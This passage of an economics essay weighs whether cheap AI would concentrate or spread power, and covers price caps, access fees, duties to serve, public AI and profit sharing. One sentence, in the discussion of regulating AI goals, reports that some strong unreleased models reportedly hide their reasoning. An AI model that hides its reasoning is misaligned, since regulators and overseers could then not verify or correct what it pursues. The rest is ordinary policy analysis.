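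Cheap AI is therefore not enough to protect displaced workers, who also need well-paid work elsewhere. Athey and Scott Morton suggest training, subsidies and more government spending on services such as teaching and nursing.

### The case that power would concentrate

Carvalho describes an extreme scenario, which he treats as a tail risk. Governments that fear foreign rivals and need economic growth exempt the leading AI companies from ordinary regulation, help finance them and limit competition between them. Other companies dismiss staff and reorganise around AI, and the AI companies then raise their prices. A low initial price could help create this dependence.

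As people lose their jobs, governments collect less income tax and come to need money from the AI companies, which gives those companies influence over public spending. The companies could also withdraw all of a foreign country's AI workers at once, much like a general strike.

Most of this scenario requires a lasting lead. Carvalho accepts that AI companies would lose much of their power to coerce others if small organisations could run equally good models themselves. But he thinks another danger would remain however cheap AI became. In the past, elites needed workers and feared unrest, which gave them a reason to accept wider voting rights, public schools and welfare. That reason weakens if AI can do the work, and it would weaken sooner if AI were cheap.

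Political rights don't depend only on being useful to employers, however. Retired people, for example, keep their votes and pensions. But they live in societies where most younger adults work, so their example offers only limited reassurance about a society where few people work.

Cheap AI could also concentrate power among the companies that use it. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because nobody can gather all the local knowledge scattered among individuals. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI weakens this argument because it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can use, and can process far more of that data than any group of managers could.

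Their model compares a chain whose head office owns every shop with one whose managers own their own. Managers who own their shops have more reason to invest in them, but a head office can make the shops work together. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the value of an investment, and α the share of an investment's value that a manager could get without the head office. If there are N shops and the head office can keep track of K of them, central ownership is certainly better when

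λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 shops and α is 1/2. If the head office can keep track of only 20 of them, λ must be above about 7.6 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, a λ above about 1.5 is enough. This assumes that managers' knowledge can reach the head office. If it can't, the shops do better under local ownership.

Retailers began to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research that links this kind of concentration to spending on information technology, but they caution that past trends may not continue as AI improves. The retail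 figures don't separate the effect of computers from the other advantages of large chains.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider what could keep decisions local. Some knowledge is hard to record, AI can fail in rare situations, and some decisions are too urgent to send to a distant centre. Laws may require a human decision, and people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the practical obstacles to matter less as AI improves, but laws and preferences could last much longer.

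### The case that power would spread

Cheap AI could also give small companies services that only large ones can afford today. The owner of a single café could buy bookkeeping, marketing and purchasing advice for a few dollars a day. Goldstein and Salib note a prediction that AI will greatly reduce the staff and capital needed to build a successful business, which may favour smaller businesses. More competition among them would pass the savings on to consumers.

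A monopolist could charge very little per token and still keep small companies out by charging a large fee to get started. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the number of firms depends on how many can cover their fixed costs. At a given level of national income, a fee for access to AI as large as a firm's other fixed costs would halve the number of firms.

In the economy that Goldstein and Salib imagine for 2045, the four AI companies' combined profit is only about 0.06 per cent of a world output of $672 trillion. Investors in AI do badly, nearly all the gains are spread widely among others, and wealth may be less unequal than today. Goldstein and Salib consider this only one plausible future, and accept that a dominant chip maker, for example, might take the gains instead. They also describe the four companies as "immensely powerful" despite their thin margins.

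Carvalho replies that the profit and power may go to companies that build on cheap AI. In the 1990s investors expected makers of internet equipment such as Cisco to earn the largest profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did better. A company with a slight advantage over its competitors could use AI to expand very fast, because it would not have to hire and train people.

Cheap AI makes it easier both to start a company and to expand one. If every café can buy the same AI bookkeeper, the bookkeeper gives none of them an advantage. An advantage has to come from something AI can't supply, such as a good location, a licence, private data or customers' trust. Power is more likely to spread in industries where newcomers can get these things.

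### Limiting the price

A price cap is the most direct way to give customers a larger share of the gains. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a cap of 0.2 would raise the share of customers served from 50 to 80 per cent and their total gain from 0.125 to 0.32. The firm's profit would fall from 0.25 to 0.16.

But if developing the AI costs 0.2 per potential customer, a company that expected the cap wouldn't develop it, and customers would get nothing. A cap of 0.28 would just cover the cost and still give customers about 0.26, more than twice their gain under an unregulated monopoly. To choose that cap, a regulator would have to know what development would cost, including failed attempts.

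Goldstein and Salib oppose regulating AI companies like electricity suppliers for a related reason. Nobody can predict well which research will succeed, so they want many companies to make large bets and some of them to earn large profits. They cite Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea that innovation is greatest when companies face some competition but can still profit from their discoveries. Even if AI is a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would not intervene for now.

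That advice suits a market where competitors soon catch up with any advance. A secure monopolist risks less by failing to improve, and Carvalho cites research showing that a company too far ahead of its rivals has less incentive to innovate. The need to pay for innovation is therefore a better argument for temporary high profits than for a permanent monopoly.

A cap also has to cover every kind of fee. Athey and Scott Morton's formulas show how a monopolist can make up for a cap on one fee by raising another. Suppose a firm can make a product for $20 without AI. With AI, it needs $2 of skilled labour per unit and pays a usage fee. It has other fixed costs of $100,000, and a 1 per cent rise in its price loses it about 3 per cent of its sales. If wages stay the same, these are the highest fees at which it would still use AI:

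| Access fee | Highest usage fee per unit |
|---|---|
| None | $18.00 |
| $100,000 | $12.14 |
| $300,000 | $8.00 |

If a regulator capped the usage fee at $8, the monopolist could add an access fee of up to $300,000. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

Crane doubts that price controls based on costs would work for giant AI firms. He expects regulators to set the goals of a firm's AI directly, for example by telling it to maximise social welfare and share the gains among everyone with a stake in the firm. This assumes that an AI's goals are easy to read because people program them. But today's models learn much of their behaviour in training, and some of the strongest unreleased ones reportedly hide their reasoning, so a regulator could set a goal without knowing whether the AI was following it. Whoever set the goal would also have enormous power.

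### A duty to serve everyone

A price cap does not stop a monopolist from refusing a customer. A law could require it to serve anyone who pays, as many electricity companies must. The law would also have to limit prices, because the firm could otherwise refuse a customer by setting a price the customer can't afford.

If the law required the same price for everyone, some people might lose access. In the first table, switching from a separate price for each customer to a single price would raise customers' total gain from zero to 0.125, but half of them would stop buying. Capping the single price could avoid this.

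It is harder to stop a monopolist from secretly giving some customers worse service. Inspectors could send the same tasks from different accounts and compare the results, although the firm might learn to recognise their tests. The law would also need exceptions for dangerous requests, such as help with building a weapon. The monopolist could abuse those exceptions to turn away customers it disliked, so somebody independent would have to hear appeals.

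### Public and sovereign AI

Governments could also give customers an alternative to the monopolist. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have suggested that governments consider funding competitors or building a public AI service. Carvalho wants democratic countries outside the United States to develop their own AI systems, so that American companies can't cut them off.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public service would achieve much, since private investment is already enormous and every AI company is competing for the same few experts. But the service would not have to match the best model to be useful. In the earlier accounting example, the company pays the monopolist $5 an hour and would lose $550,000 a year if the monopolist refused to serve it. If a public AI could do the work for $20 an hour, the company would lose only $150,000. An order to sell copies of the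 monopolist's model could protect customers in a similar way.

A public service would need independent management. Otherwise the government could refuse or monitor its critics just as a private monopolist could.

### Sharing the profits

The gains could also reach everyone without a low price, and be spread more evenly than if the AI were free. Suppose the monopolist charged each customer exactly what the AI was worth to them, then divided its profit equally among all customers. Each would receive 0.5. If the AI were free, customers would also gain 0.5 on average, but those who valued it most would gain 1 and those who valued it least would gain nothing.

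Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention public wealth funds and dividends for everyone, without endorsing them. These ideas are hardest to apply in countries that import their AI. Carvalho points out that a foreign company can move its profits to a tax haven by charging its local branches for using its technology.

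Carvalho also expects elites to lose interest in a universal income once they no longer need workers. If so, citizens could more easily secure a share of the profits before AI replaced most of their work than afterwards.

A share of the profits would not by itself give citizens control. People could receive a dividend and still have no way to stop the firm from cutting off a newspaper's access to its AI. Voting shares would help, but if the government cast the votes on the public's behalf, politicians would gain control. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials, to protect citizens' interests against a small elite. He accepts that these legislators might be less expert and less accountable than elected ones.
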